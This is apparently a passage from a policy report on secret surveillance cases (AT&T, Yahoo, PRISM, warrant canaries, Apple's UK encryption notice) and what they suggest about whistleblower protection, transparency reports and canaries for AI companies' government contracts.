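This was strong evidence of what AT&T had connected, but it revealed little about what the NSA did with its copy. President Bush later said that the government was monitoring only communications linked to al-Qaeda. Klein had never seen inside the cabinets and could not rule out that the machines discarded all other communications. He objected that the agency took all the data first and promised to select lawfully afterwards, which he compared to sending the tax authorities a blank check.

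### How Klein's documents became public

In January 2004 Klein wrote down what he knew. He retired that May and put his notes in a drawer, afraid of the consequences. In December 2005 *The New York Times* revealed that the government was wiretapping without warrants, and he expected the rest to come out. Instead, officials threatened to prosecute anyone with a security clearance who talked. Klein had no clearance, so he concluded that the threat did not apply to him and he would have to speak out himself.

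On January 20, 2006, he rang the doorbell of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in San Francisco, and asked whether its staff cared about privacy. Cohn, then EFF's legal director, writes that people in the industry had hinted at mass surveillance for years, but none would go on the record or hand over documents.

Members of Congress did not answer Klein's letters. The *Los Angeles Times* planned a front-page story but dropped it after talking to the NSA's director and to John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence. In an interview with Computerwoche, Klein blamed government pressure. Dean Baquet, the editor of the *Los Angeles Times*, denied this and said his staff could not work out what was going on. *The New York Times* published a story after showing the documents to experts. *Wired News* posted Klein's statement and document excerpts on May 22,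 2006, according to a court filing in *Hepting et al v. AT&T Corp. et al*. At that time, the public copy of his declaration to the court still had passages blacked out, and the splitters had been running for more than three years.

Receiving the documents was risky too. After EFF filed them in court on March 31, a Justice Department lawyer told Cohn that papers can be classified without being marked, and that if these were classified, it was illegal for her to have them. While its lawyers looked up the prison sentence for this offense, EFF sent a set to Washington over a secure government fax machine.

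AT&T responded that the law did not permit it to comment, and that it gave customer information to the government only as "specifically authorized under the law". That second claim could be true whether or not the room existed, because it depended on the government lawyers' secret interpretation of what the law authorized.

### Hepting, the 2008 immunity and Jewel

EFF sued AT&T on behalf of its customers in *Hepting v. AT&T*. The government asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit under the state secrets privilege, which lets the executive keep evidence out of a case if disclosure would harm national security. The judge refused in July 2006, and the government and AT&T appealed. Before the appeals court ruled, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act of 2008, which gave telecoms companies retroactive immunity.

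The immunity required a court to dismiss a case if the Attorney General certified, for example, that the company had acted on a written assurance that the program was lawful and authorized by the President, or that the company had provided no help at all. If he declared that disclosure would harm national security, the court had to keep the ground for dismissal secret. AT&T's customers therefore could not learn from the dismissal of *Hepting* even whether the company had taken part.

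Supporters of immunity argued that after the September 11 attacks companies had to rely on the government's word about what was legal, and that if courts punished them for it, others would refuse to help in the next emergency. That is a fair reason not to make AT&T pay damages, but a weaker reason to end the case without a finding on what happened. Congress could have required a finding and still protected the company.

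EFF then sued the NSA in *Jewel v. NSA*, and the case lasted almost 14 years. EFF was a party, so its account of the judges' reasoning is not neutral, but the sequence of rulings is a matter of record. The district court first dismissed the case because the customers had shown no concrete injury of their own, and an appeals court revived it in 2011. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents that led the government to confirm the program for tapping the internet backbone. The district court rejected the state secrets argument that July. But in 2015 it ruled that the customers had not proved that the program worked as they alleged, and that the state secrets privilege blocked the evidence they would need.

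To bring the case, a customer had to prove that the NSA had copied his or her own messages, but the records that could prove it were secret. When the judge let EFF demand evidence from the NSA in 2016, the agency gave its substantive answers only to the judge. It also refused to authenticate leaked documents, so Snowden had to swear that one of them was the report he had seen at work. In 2014, EFF had discovered that the government was destroying records it had collected, despite a court order to preserve them. Any plan that relies on a government customer to keep the query log runs a similar risk.

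The district court dismissed the remaining claims in 2019, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2021. On June 13, 2022, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Jewel v. National Security Agency* (2022). No court in either case ruled on whether copying the traffic was legal, even though Klein's documents were undisputed and the government had admitted that the program existed.

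### Yahoo's email scanner

In 2015 Yahoo's lawyers received a classified order to search all incoming email for a particular set of characters. Chief executive Marissa Mayer and general counsel Ron Bell decided to comply, partly because they expected to lose in court, as Yahoo had in an earlier challenge. Without telling the company's security team, they asked the email engineers to write a program that would copy matching messages and store them for the government to collect remotely, according to Reuters' *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail Users* (2016).

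The security team found the program in May 2015, within weeks of its installation, and thought hackers had broken in. The team ended its investigation when it learned that Mayer had approved the software. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer, resigned and told his staff that she had left him out of a decision that hurt users' security. He said a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored messages. In June he announced he was joining Facebook and gave no hint of a problem at Yahoo.

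The public learned of the scanning on October 4, 2016, when Reuters published the accounts of two former employees and a third person who knew about the events. The security team had learned of it about 17 months earlier.

Yahoo first replied only that it was a law-abiding company. The next day it called the article misleading and said that the scanning described in it "does not exist on our systems". The Intercept (2016) pointed out that the statement was carefully worded. It was in the present tense, and the ABA Journal noted that unnamed sources soon told *The New York Times* that the program was no longer running. The statement could therefore have been accurate and still misled most readers.

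Two weeks later Yahoo (2016) wrote to James Clapper, the director of national intelligence. The company said it was "unable to respond in detail" and asked him to confirm whether the order existed and, if it did, to declassify it. If Reuters' sources were right, Bell, who signed the letter, already knew whether the order existed, but the law prevented him from saying so.

Clapper's office would not discuss specific techniques. It told reporters, including Fox News, that surveillance under the foreign intelligence law was narrowly focused, did not use generic keywords and faced "rigorous oversight by all three branches of government". Unnamed officials gave *The New York Times* more detail in an article that Stanford Law School excerpted. They said a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves such surveillance in secret, had issued an individual order to find a digital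 "signature" linked to a state-sponsored terrorist group. Yahoo had complied with the help of its existing filters for spam and child pornography.

In Reuters' *U.S. Pressed to Disclose Secret Court's Order on Yahoo Email Search* (2016), three former employees disputed that the program was a change to the spam filters. They said it was a module attached to the Linux kernel, the core of the mail servers' operating system, far below the software that sorts mail. Many employees could inspect the spam filters, so a change there would have been open to ordinary internal review, but the module was hard to find and interpret. Their account fits better with the report that the security team suspected a break-in, although that detail also comes from former staff. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because they have never seen the order or the code.

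They cannot settle the legal question either. Robert Litt, the top lawyer in Clapper's office, argued in Reuters' *Yahoo Email Scanning For U.S. Spy Agency Shows Push to Recast Privacy* (2016) that a computer scanning messages, as email services do for viruses, should not count as a search requiring a warrant. On that view, software could read everyone's mail, and no search would occur until it showed a person the results. A government lawyer could similarly argue that having an AI model read the files does not violate a stated limit on mass surveillance if an analyst sees only a summary.

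After the story appeared, officials briefed staff of the congressional intelligence and judiciary committees but did not expect to release the Yahoo order, according to Reuters' *Why a Secret Court Order to Yahoo Will Likely Remain Hidden* (2016). A law passed in June 2015 requires the government to publish the secret court's significant rulings, but the Yahoo order apparently predates it, and the government argued that the law did not cover older rulings. Getting the last seven rulings that the government considered significant took more than seven years and a lawsuit. One of them, with its date blacked out, combined a surveillance warrant with an order for technical assistance, but EFF does not link it to Yahoo.

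### What gave the programs away

AT&T and Yahoo each confined the secret to lawyers, executives and the few people who had to do the work. They didn't tell the unionized technicians who kept AT&T's system running or the security team that looked for intruders at Yahoo. Those employees were the most likely to notice a dim signal or an unfamiliar program, and they investigated because nobody had given them a cover story. AT&T's program ran for about three years before Klein's documents reached the public and for ten before the government confirmed it. Yahoo's became public in less than a year and a half, but the government has never officially confirmed the order.

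Formal channels did little in either case. Yahoo's security staff raised the alarm inside the company, but their inquiry ended when it reached the chief executive, who had approved the program. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted Christopher Soghoian, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, as writing that the oversight system had "totally failed". That may be too strong, since some members of the intelligence committees may have known about the order before the press did, though they could not have told the public.

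Accidental discovery is less likely on a classified network, where everyone with access has promised secrecy. But an engineer without a clearance, working in the AI company's ordinary offices, might still see traces, such as a request to train a version of the model that refuses less, a changed classifier setting in shared code, or a monitoring feed that has stopped. She would be in roughly Klein's position, with partial evidence and more legal freedom to describe it than her cleared colleagues have.

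### Whistleblower protection for AI company staff

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks that worried them were legal. Stated limits raise the same problem, because a company usually announces a limit to rule out something the law allows.

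| Law or channel | Whom staff may tell | What they may report | Main gap for classified government use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with power over them or the problem | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | Lawful federal activity does not count as a catastrophic risk |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Congress, the Justice Department or their employer, among others | Security flaws, breaches of federal law, or a failure to deal with serious danger | Congress has not passed it |
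| Defense contractor law (10 U.S.C. 4701) | Congress, inspectors general, Pentagon contract officials, or company staff who investigate misconduct | Lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority, or danger to the public | Excludes work for intelligence agencies |
| Intelligence contractor law (50 U.S.C. 3234) | Inspectors general, agency heads, the director of national intelligence, or the intelligence committees | Much the same | The executive branch enforces it, not the courts |
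| EU AI Office reporting tool | The AI Office | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | The act exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It bars the developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel. Late amendments narrowed the protected group to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). An engineer who maintains a government deployment may not qualify. Even if she does, the law may not protect a report about mass surveillance, which does not normally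 cause deaths or property damage on that scale.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would reach further. It would protect employees who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even when nobody has broken a law. An employee who suffered retaliation could win back her job and receive double back pay. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have urged the committee in charge of the bill to take it up. But in June 2026 LegisLetter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*, listed no action since the bill's introduction. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still calling on Congress to widen the federal proposals.

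Staff who work on Pentagon contracts already have better protection under the defense contractor law. They need only a reasonable belief that they are reporting misconduct, and they can sue for retaliation if the Pentagon does not grant relief within 210 days. But the law has a broad exception for intelligence agencies, which covers contractor employees who report on such an agency's activities or who learned of the problem while working for one. These agencies include the Defense Intelligence Agency and the NSA, so staff lack this protection in much of the work where mass surveillance is most likely. A Senate bill, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026, was on the House floor schedule for November 30, according to Newsroom America.

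Congress created a separate route for complaints about classified intelligence matters in 1998. An employee or contractor can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The agency head then has seven days to pass a credible complaint to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee can still approach the committees, but must follow the agency's instructions for doing so securely. Urgent concerns include serious abuses and violations of law but exclude "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters".

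The Future of Life Institute's safety index found in the summer of 2025 that OpenAI was the only leading AI developer it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy. The policy offers several internal routes, including an anonymous hotline, and recognizes employees' right to report to government agencies. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the framework and a route to the board for complaints about the official in charge of it. A route to the board would have been useful at Yahoo, but Anthropic's framework is separate from the usage policy that limits government customers, so it might not cover a report about surveillance.

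Protection for insiders is also hard to enforce. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Employees who watched this could not tell whether it was retaliation, and some may have decided not to raise objections of their own.

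In November 2025 the European Commission opened the AI Office's reporting tool for anonymous tips about breaches of the AI Act, and said that from August 2026 EU whistleblower law would protect people who send them. A European employee could use the tool to report that a company had misled the AI Office about a general-purpose model, but an American with a security clearance would probably be committing a crime by using it to describe a Pentagon deployment.

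### A cleared engineer and a lawful breach

Suppose an engineer with a security clearance helps run her company's model in a classified cloud that a military command uses. She notices that analysts are loading phone location files bought from a data broker and asking for the daily movements of named Americans. The command's lawyers have approved the work. Her company has publicly said that its model will not be used this way.

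She can first tell a manager who has a clearance and a need to know. The company could complain to the command, tighten a classifier or end the contract, but each step could anger a customer that has already labeled one AI company a supply chain risk. Managers might instead read the contract narrowly and decide that it permits the use. If they do nothing, she can go to the Pentagon's inspector general or to a congressional committee with cleared staff. She cannot tell a journalist, a friend at another company or the public.

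Her protection depends on how she describes the problem. It would be much weaker if she wrote that the use was legal but broke her employer's promise, because breaking a promise on a company's website is not illegal, and a breach of contract by the command usually isn't either. She would do better to report the surveillance as possibly illegal. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, and whether agencies can avoid this by paying a broker is still disputed. She could therefore reasonably believe the practice is unlawful, even if the command's lawyers turn out to be right, and the defense contractor law would then protect her from reprisal.

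She may also have a case against her employer. If the company keeps assuring investors or customers that it enforces the limit after learning that enforcement has failed, the assurance could be deceptive under securities or consumer law. Most whistleblower laws protect such reports, but her proof would be classified, so she could not simply attach it to a complaint.

If the customer were the Defense Intelligence Agency, she would lose the protection of the defense contractor law, including her right to sue. She would have to rely on the intelligence contractor law and ask the executive branch to punish retaliation by one of its own agencies or contractors. The inspector general who received her complaint might conclude that the lawyers had approved the program and that she simply disagreed with the policy. Inspectors general also have less job security than they used to, because President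 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

The public would probably not learn of the breach through any of these channels. An inspector general can classify the report, and a committee can question the agency behind closed doors. A legislator can sometimes force a disclosure. Senator Ron Wyden blocked the confirmation of a new NSA director until the agency admitted, in a letter released in January 2024, that it bought records of Americans' internet use. If the engineer's complaint reached someone like Wyden, the public might eventually learn that the military was tracking Americans with purchased data. They would be less likely to learn which company's model it had used, or that the company had promised to prevent it.

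## Reports and warrant canaries under US and British secrecy orders

A company that receives a secret order usually cannot describe it, but the law may let the company publish a rough total of such orders in a transparency report. Some companies also publish a warrant canary, a statement that they have received no secret orders, which they remove if they receive one. Canaries depend on the government being unable to make a company keep publishing a statement that has become false, and no court is publicly known to have decided whether it can. Transparency reports and canaries both became common after June 2013, when leaked documents about an NSA program called PRISM damaged public trust in America's largest internet companies.

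### PRISM and Yahoo's secret court case

The documents were slides that Edward Snowden gave to *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post*. They described collection "directly from the servers" of nine providers. *Apple denies feeding customer secrets to a U.S. spy agency* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2013) lists them as Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook, PalTalk, AOL, Skype, YouTube and Apple. Apple responded that it had never heard of PRISM and gave no government agency "direct access to our servers". Other companies also denied giving direct access, according to *Internet Companies Deny Offering Government Access to Customer Data* (Phillip, Martinez and Stern, 2013). James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said the press reports contained numerous inaccuracies and that the program targeted only non-Americans outside the United States.

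The denials were probably accurate but left out what mattered to customers. GBH's *Tech giants deny granting NSA direct access to servers* (2013) summarizes a *New York Times* report that companies including Apple and Google had negotiated with the government over how to supply the data. Just Security quotes a later explanation of the procedure from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. The FBI, acting for the NSA, sends the provider a selector, such as an email address, and the provider must hand over the messages sent to or from it. This doesn't require government employees to log in to the company's servers, or anyone at the company to know the NSA's code name for the program.

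In 2007 the US government ordered Yahoo to help monitor people believed to be outside the United States. Yahoo refused and fought the orders in court, but could not say so publicly. It argued that the orders violated its customers' constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2014), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruled against the company on April 25, 2008. On May 9 the government asked the court to hold Yahoo in contempt, and the court refused to suspend its order during an appeal. Yahoo filed a report on its compliance five days later.

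The US government called for Yahoo to be fined $250,000 a day if it did not comply, according to Yost's *U.S. threatened Yahoo with daily fine if it did not comply* (2014). The fine was to double each week, according to DW's *US threatened Yahoo fines on emails* (2014), so Yahoo would have owed $2 million a day by the fourth week. Yahoo lost its appeal in August 2008. With the court's permission, the government also showed papers from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to comply, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*.

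The appeal court published a version of its ruling in January 2009 but left out Yahoo's name, so when PRISM became public, newspapers listed Yahoo as a participant but could not report that it had resisted. The government released most of the case papers in September 2014. Ron Bell, Yahoo's general counsel, said they showed how the company "had to fight every step of the way". Within a year, Bell and his chief executive decided to install the secret email scanner without resisting, so an accurate record of Yahoo's past resistance would have been a poor guide to what it did next.

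### What a reporting band hides

After the PRISM stories, companies wanted to publish exact totals to show that secret orders affected only a small share of their users. Google, Microsoft and others asked the surveillance court for permission, and in January 2014 they settled with the government. The settlement let a company either report the number of each type of order separately in bands of 1,000, starting at 0-999, or combine all its national security orders in bands of 250, starting at 0-249.

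A National Security Letter is a demand for customer records that the FBI can issue without a judge's approval, usually with a gag order. *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design* (Wexler, 2014) reports that the FBI issued more than 15,000 of these letters seeking information on Americans in 2012. In 2015, Congress wrote into law the numerical bands that companies may use to report how many secrecy orders they receive. It also added narrower options, including a band of 100 for a company that combines a full year's orders.

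Bands can be useful when the numbers are large. In its first report under the settlement, Yahoo said orders for the content of communications covered 30,000 to 30,999 accounts in the first half of 2013. Yahoo had hundreds of millions of users, so readers could see that the government was not using those orders to collect everyone's mail.

Reports are much less informative when the numbers are small. A company that reports 0-249 orders may have received none, and its figure would stay the same if the true number rose from 3 to 240. The number of orders also doesn't measure how many people they affect. The 2015 order requiring Yahoo to scan all incoming email would have added one to the total, the same as an order about a single account. The settlement also delayed figures on new products for two years, so readers could not use a report to see how a government had responded to a new technology.

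Twitter wanted to publish exact figures, including zeros for types of order it had never received. The FBI said Twitter's draft report contained classified information, and Twitter sued in October 2014. A federal judge ruled for the government in 2020. In March 2023 the federal appeals court for the western states upheld that ruling, accepting that exact figures could help foreign adversaries work out which services the government was watching. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024. The judges had read classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers could not see, so outsiders cannot fully assess the ruling. In practice, a company now needs the government's agreement before publishing an exact count of secret orders, however small.

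### Silence and compelled lies

Companies try to get around gag orders with warrant canaries, which are statements that they have received no secret order and which they stop repeating once one arrives. The theory is that a gag order can forbid a company to speak, but forcing it to publish a false statement interferes more seriously with free speech. When the government compels someone to express a message, American courts usually apply their strictest test, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive method would serve it.

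Wexler argued that a false canary might fail this test because the government already had a less restrictive option, which was to let the company switch to a reporting band. She also thought canaries weakened the government's argument that gag orders suppress only information the government itself has supplied, because a company with a canary was already speaking on the subject before the order arrived.

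Many lawyers doubt that a judge would accept the distinction. Removing the statement is meant to tell readers that an order has arrived, which the gag order prohibits. Moxie Marlinspike, co-creator of the messaging app Signal, wrote that every lawyer he had consulted expected a removal to have the same legal consequences as an open announcement. Schneier (2016), in *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*, called the canary a "high-school trick" that would not fool judges, though he conceded that it seemed to be working so far.

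The Twitter ruling strengthens the doubters' case, because the government won even though the appeals court applied the strictest test. But Twitter was asking to publish figures, so the judges did not have to decide whether the government may force a company to lie. Other countries can settle that question by statute. In 2015 Australia made it a crime to disclose whether or not a warrant for certain journalists' phone and internet records exists, which rules out a canary about those warrants.

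The US government also limits what a canary can cover. A company that has never received a national security order may say so. But Just Security's *Bye-Bye Birdie* explains that once a company has received one type of order, the government forbids it to deny receiving any other type. The company therefore cannot publish a separate canary for each type and remove only the one that has become false.

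### How to read a missing statement

In September 2014 readers noticed that Apple had dropped a statement that it had received no orders under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the law the NSA used to collect Americans' phone records. Some inferred that Apple had received one. Wexler thought it was probably a false alarm, caused by a change in the format of Apple's report.

The evidence was stronger when Reddit's canary disappeared. In January 2015 the online forum reported 55 requests for user data and said that it had never received a National Security Letter or any other classified request. Its next report, in March 2016, omitted that statement. Chief executive Steve Huffman told users he had "been advised not to say anything one way or the other", as Meyer recounts in *How Reddit Strongly Hinted It Received a Secret Surveillance Order* (2016). Few companies would need such advice if they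 had only changed the wording of a standard report. But users could not tell whether the request concerned one account or millions, or whether Reddit was challenging it, and Schneier could think of nothing useful to do with the information.

Canary Watch tried to monitor warrant canaries systematically. EFF and four partner organizations began with 11 canaries and were tracking almost 70 a year later, when they stopped accepting new ones. They said the project had achieved its goals, including popularizing the idea. They had also found changes hard to interpret, because some canaries lapsed and came back, while others vanished along with the websites that hosted them. Pinterest was one of the clearer cases. It had reported zero National Security Letters and then switched to reporting 0-249, according to Threatpost's *Canary Watch Project Runs Its Course*. EFF's Cooper Quintin thought the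 change strongly implied that Pinterest had received a request, because otherwise it could have continued to report zero.

How much a reader should infer from a dropped canary depends on the chance that the company receives an order, the chance that it drops the canary for an innocent reason, and the chance that it drops the canary if an order arrives. Suppose 1,000 companies publish canaries and 100 of them (10%) receive an order during the year. Of the other 900, 45 (5%) drop theirs because of a redesign, a new lawyer or forgetfulness.

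If every company that receives an order removes its canary, 145 canaries disappear, 100 of them at companies that have received an order. In that case, the chance that a removal reflects an order is 100 in 145, or 69%, and a company whose canary is still up has not received one.

Now suppose that only half the companies with an order remove the statement, because the rest fear prosecution or the government has persuaded them to leave it up. Then 95 canaries disappear, 50 of them because of an order, so the chance that a missing canary means an order falls to 53%. Of the 905 canaries still up, 50 are false. A reader who initially put the chance of an order at 10% should still put it at 5.5% after seeing that a company's canary is up.

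| Assumptions | Chance of an order if the canary disappears | Chance of an order if it stays up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% receive an order, 5% innocent removals, company always removes | 69% | 0% |
| The same, but company removes only half the time | 53% | 5.5% |
| 1% receive an order, 5% innocent removals, company always removes | 17% | 0% |
| 10% receive an order, 20% innocent removals, company always removes | 36% | 0% |

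The last two rows show that false alarms can easily outnumber real ones when orders are rare or when the company often rewrites its pages. Readers do not know which row applies to a given company. The most important unknown is whether the company would remove the statement, which depends on confidential legal advice.

### Demands for push-notification data

Transparency reports can also omit an entire kind of surveillance. When a messaging app alerts a user to a new message, the alert normally passes through Apple's or Google's servers. Those companies therefore hold records of which app sent an alert, when, and to which device. A government can use these records to link an anonymous app account to a real person.

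In December 2023 Senator Ron Wyden wrote to the US attorney general that governments were secretly demanding these records. His office had received a tip in the spring of 2022, but Apple and Google told his staff that the government restricted what they could say. Neither company's transparency report had a separate category for the demands. After the letter became public, Apple said the federal government had prohibited it from sharing any information and that it would now include such requests in its reporting. Google said its published totals had already included them.

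Google's response shows that a report can count every request in its totals and still keep readers from learning about a practice. Someone who saw the total rise by a few hundred would have had no reason to think about push notifications. The companies started to discuss the missing category only after a tip and a senator willing to publish had revealed the practice.

### Apple's encryption in Britain

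Apple's withdrawal of a security feature in Britain gave users a clearer signal than the removal of a warrant canary could. The British government can serve a company with a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help with warrants and may require it to be able to remove encryption. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 forbids the company to disclose the notice without permission (Keenan and Basri, 2026, *The Ticker Tape*).

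On February 7, 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that Apple had received a notice requiring access to encrypted data that users worldwide stored on iCloud. The notice targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read their backups, photos or notes. Later that month, Apple withdrew the setting for new users in Britain. On its support page, Apple wrote that it was "deeply disappointed" and that the setting was still available everywhere else. It gave no reason for the withdrawal and did not mention an order.

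Readers easily inferred the reason, because Apple sells its products partly on privacy and had nothing obvious to gain from weakening them in a single country. Anyone in Britain could also verify the change in a phone's settings. Wexler had predicted this kind of signal in 2014, writing that if Apple suddenly withdrew a claim about its encryption, users might deduce that a government had compelled it to.

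However, the press leak came first and supplied most of the detail. Users could have guessed from the product change alone that the British government was involved, but not which power it had used or that the demand reportedly reached users abroad. Users got a signal from the product only because Apple chose to withdraw the feature. If Apple had quietly built a way to read the data, the setting would have stayed on the screen and users would have kept trusting it.

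Apple challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The government asked for complete secrecy and objected to the court listing a hearing even without the parties' names. Singh and Johnson (2025), in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, said that hiding the existence of a hearing would be "a truly extraordinary step". In April 2025 they made public the parties' names and the subject of the case.

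That August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a second order in September, this time aimed at British users, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. Apple's first case ended that month because of a "change in circumstances", and the company began another in July 2026. Privacy International, the civil liberties group Liberty (2026) and two individuals have a separate claim.

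On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Keenan and Basri call this the first time a court has confirmed a specific surveillance order against the British government's wishes. The government had argued that even confirming the notice would harm national security. But newspapers had cited official sources, and *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that the tribunal inferred the government had authorized those briefings. Confirmation would therefore tell hostile readers little new. The Home Office said it had investigated the leaks and found no government source, but gave the judges no details. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out that it also produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures had caused any damage.

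The notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. The judges who gave the ruling expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). They also quote a letter from two members of the US Congress, who wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general but prohibited it from discussing the matter further with Congress. New users in Britain still cannot turn on the setting.

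After the ruling, a government spokesperson said that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its existing ability to help the police, and that elected governments and judges should make such decisions, not company boardrooms. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports the opposing view of information security lecturer Andrew Dwyer that a notice capable of removing encryption from millions of users does not need the secrecy of a live operation. His point applies to AI contracts too, because the general terms on which an agency may use a model are less sensitive than what an analyst asked it on a particular day.

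### What AI companies report now

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government demands for data, and Anthropic also publishes counts of banned accounts. Google's company-wide reports include counts of government requests to remove content and of demands for user data, with national security orders given in ranges. None of the three publishes figures on how government customers use its models or how often it has enforced a limit against a government customer.

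The companies can write about state users when they choose to. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts with suspected links to Chinese government bodies. Some of the users had asked for help planning tools to monitor social media. OpenAI could see those requests because they came through its ordinary service, and it had no contract to lose by exposing them. A company whose model runs on a classified Pentagon network can't see requests in this way, and it does have a contract to lose.

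AI companies have also removed public statements in ways that resembled the removal of a warrant canary. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, saying it wanted the policy to be clearer and easier to apply. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Both companies later signed classified agreements with the Pentagon, OpenAI about two years after its change and Google about 14 months after. Readers who took the deletions as a sign of closer military work were right, but the deletions did not show what terms the companies would accept.

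### A report on government contracts

A useful report would start with four numbers. Each needs a definition strict enough that the company cannot reach a comfortable zero by interpretation.

| What the company would count | What it would tell outsiders | Definition it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Government contracts with altered limits | Whether the public policy describes the real terms | Any contract whose wording on a stated limit differs from the public wording |
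| Deployments without the provider's classifiers | Where the provider has no automatic check of its own | Any deployment where the provider cannot run or update its classifiers, or see their results |
| Violations found | Whether the checks catch anything | Every case that reviewers judged to be a breach, including those the customer disputes |
| Suspensions | Whether the provider acts on what it finds | Any loss of access, even brief, because of a breach |

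Suppose a company has 12 government contracts, each with one deployment. It reports five contracts with altered limits, three deployments without classifiers, two violations and no suspensions. A legislator could ask which limits had changed and why neither violation led to a suspension. She would also know that the company's own checks covered at most nine deployments. If the company had not reported the number of deployments without classifiers, she might assume that the two violations were the total across all 12.

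Even the first two numbers in an Anthropic report for 2025 would have shown at least one government contract with altered limits and at least one deployment where the company could not see the monitoring results. Outsiders learned both facts in detail only from the 2026 litigation.

The vague wording in the current contracts would make the violations figure the hardest to trust. If a contract bans only "intentional" surveillance of Americans, the company and the agency can agree that a questionable search was incidental and report zero violations. The numbers of cases flagged by a classifier and reviewed by staff would be harder to explain away, although most flags would probably be false alarms. A company could publish all three figures so that readers could see, for example, whether 4,000 flags had led to 12 reviews and no violations.

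Classification would be a serious obstacle. The government can classify even harmless-looking totals, and the Twitter ruling suggests that courts would defer to it. Reporting bands would not help, because a provider may have only a few dozen government contracts, so every possible count would fall in the 0-249 band. A yes-or-no statement might be easier to clear for release. "At least one government deployment runs without our classifiers" identifies no agency or mission and would help a foreign spy very little, since the spy cannot reach the classified network. Violation counts are more sensitive, because a sudden rise could reveal an investigation, but the company could delay publishing them by a year.

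A government contract is voluntary, so an AI provider can ask for permission to publish these figures before it signs. Yahoo and Apple had no such opportunity because they received orders they could not refuse. Anthropic's exclusion shows the risk of asking for terms the Pentagon dislikes, but a yearly count would not interfere with any operation.

### A canary on contract terms

A canary about government contracts would have to be more specific than "we have not relaxed our limits". For example, Anthropic's published page on exceptions shows that its usage policy provides for tailored terms, so the company could argue that an agency with looser restrictions was still following the policy. A stricter statement might read: "As of January 1, every government contract bans the use of our models for mass domestic surveillance, in the same words as our public policy." A second could cover enforcement: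 "On every government deployment, our staff can see what our classifiers flag."

Anthropic could not have published the second statement in 2025 because of its Pentagon deployment. Google could not publish it either if press reports are right that it cannot see queries on air-gapped networks. OpenAI could publish it if its cloud system works as the company describes. Even before any statement was removed, a refusal to publish one would be informative, because a company could not blame a secret order for never having published it. The first statement would also expose small differences in wording. A company would have to take it down if its public policy stated that customers "must not" use a model for surveillance and a contract stated only that they "should not".

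The legal position is weaker than for an ordinary warrant canary, because a contractor has usually agreed to secrecy, while a company that receives an order has not. In 1980 the US Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's written promise to submit his work for review before publication, even though the government did not claim that his book contained classified information. An agency's contract could similarly forbid the provider to comment on its terms, and a court might treat removing a canary as a comment. Before signing, the provider would do better to get written permission to remove the canary.

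Separate statements for surveillance, weapons and monitoring would show readers which limit had changed. The government would probably resist them for the same reason it does not allow separate canaries for different types of secret order.

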